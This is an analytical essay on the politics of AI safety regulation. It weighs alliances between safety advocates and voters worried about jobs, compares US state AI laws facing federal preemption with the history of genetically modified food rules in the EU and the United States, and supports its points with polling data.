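On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, reports that Sanders, on the left, spoke at the event and that Bannon, on the populist right, attended. Representative Greg Casar won applause by proposing to ban "AI systems that are too powerful for humans to control", and he and Sanders were about to publish a bill against superintelligence. Janssen thought the desire to take on the AI industry was real but found it unclear what action would follow.

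People who worry about catastrophic risk from AI disagree about whether to campaign for public support. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in 2023 that safety advocates had relied too much on private influence over companies and officials and should take their case to the public. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argued in 2025 against trying to build a popular movement for AI safety, because its founders would struggle to steer it and it could make AI safety a partisan issue.

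Those who favour alliances can point out that few voters care most about catastrophe. Job losses are a more immediate concern. The share of American workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete rose seven points in a year to 27 percent, according to *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said he could picture driverless trucks on the motorway day and night. In Blue Rose Research (2026), 65 percent of respondents most wanted changes that would meet people's basic economic needs, and 27 percent most wanted changes to the kind of country America is. A movement that talks only about superintelligence would not address what most of these people want.

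Navigator's list of concerns suggests that the alliance could be genuine. Asked for their two greatest concerns, 44 percent of respondents chose safety and security, a category that included cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity. Thirty-five percent chose the economy, and the same share chose effects on society, such as fake content and students failing to learn. But because the safety category was so broad, some of the 44 percent may have been thinking only about scams.

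The case against alliances is that angry voters usually want something other than model tests, as the local votes on data centres showed. A legislator can satisfy them without requiring audits of frontier developers. The EU's ban on nudification apps, for example, responded to public anger without requiring any such audits.

Rules that rest on a grievance can also be dropped once the grievance is gone. A town that banned data centres over electricity prices might lift the ban if a developer paid for its own power station. People who supported safety laws because they feared for their jobs might stop defending those laws if AI turned out to create jobs. The coalition's members disagree about taxes, unions and much else, so a change of government could break it up.

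Safety advocates can propose adding audit and incident-reporting clauses to a bill whose support comes from voters worried about jobs or children, and most of those voters would have no reason to object. Sponsors have long combined popular and obscure provisions in this way. But when sponsors have to give something up in final negotiations, they are likely to keep the child-safety clause that voters will remember and drop the audit clause that hardly anyone has heard of.

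So far, such coalitions seem better at stopping laws than at writing them. In June 2025, governors, child-safety groups and Bannon's listeners had different reasons but needed to agree only that Congress should not override the states. The Illinois law, which has the strongest audit rules of the three state laws, grew mainly out of earlier bills and had OpenAI's support. An alliance with the backlash has yet to produce a strong rule on frontier models, so it is probably most useful for protecting state laws against preemption.

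### Genetically modified food

Genetically modified (GM) food is a useful precedent because scientists and the public disagreed about it for decades and governments had to choose between them. In Pew's 2014 surveys, 88 percent of American scientists who belonged to a large scientific society said GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of the public. That 51-point gap was wider than the 39-point gap Pew later found between AI experts and the public on whether AI would be good for the country.

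The EU sided with the public and approved no new GM crops or foods between 1998 and 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the delay at the World Trade Organization, which ruled against the EU in 2006, but the approval process stayed slow. A 2015 law let each member state ban farmers from growing GM crops, and more than half did. Farmers in the EU still grow only one GM crop commercially, a type of maize, mostly in Spain. EU negotiators did not agree to loosen the rules for many gene-edited plants until December 2025.

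The restrictions lasted even though fear of GM food became less prominent. When Eurobarometer asked Europeans in 2019 to choose their main worries about food, 27 percent chose GM ingredients, fewer than chose pesticide residues or additives. The approval system helped, because each crop stayed out until it was approved, and national governments often could not reach the majority needed to approve one. Shoppers also gave up little, since they could still buy ordinary maize and tomatoes. Europe did not impose a ban where it would have been expensive, and its farmers feed their animals millions of tonnes of imported GM soya each year.

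In the United States, by contrast, a popular rule on the same technology lost support after opponents campaigned on its cost. In 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on GM food. A September poll for the *Los Angeles Times* found 61 percent in favor and 25 percent against. Food and seed companies then spent about $46 million, roughly five times as much as the other side, largely on adverts warning that labels would raise grocery bills. By late October the lead had shrunk to two points, and on election day the measure lost with 48.6 percent of the vote.

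Vermont did pass a law requiring labels on GM food, and it took effect on 1 July 2016. Later that month, Congress overrode it with a weaker national rule that let companies put the information behind a code for shoppers to scan. National polls at the time found that about nine in ten Americans wanted GM food labelled. Congress could override state AI safety laws in the same way, with a federal law that keeps the name of the rule but removes much of its force.

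AI safety rules should be more secure than Europe's GM rules in one respect, because expert opinion is not against them. Most scientists thought GM food was safe, so critics could always say that Europe's restrictions ignored the evidence. But AI experts were about as likely as the public to tell Pew that government would regulate AI too little.

In other respects, AI rules are more vulnerable than GM food rules. European shoppers could avoid GM food without noticing any loss, while more than half of American voters use AI every week and would notice if a new model arrived late or not at all. Inspectors can test a shipment of maize at a port, but people can download an open model from a server in another country. One country's refusal to plant GM maize did little harm to its neighbours or its army, whereas governments fear that slower AI development would leave them weaker than China or the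 United States.
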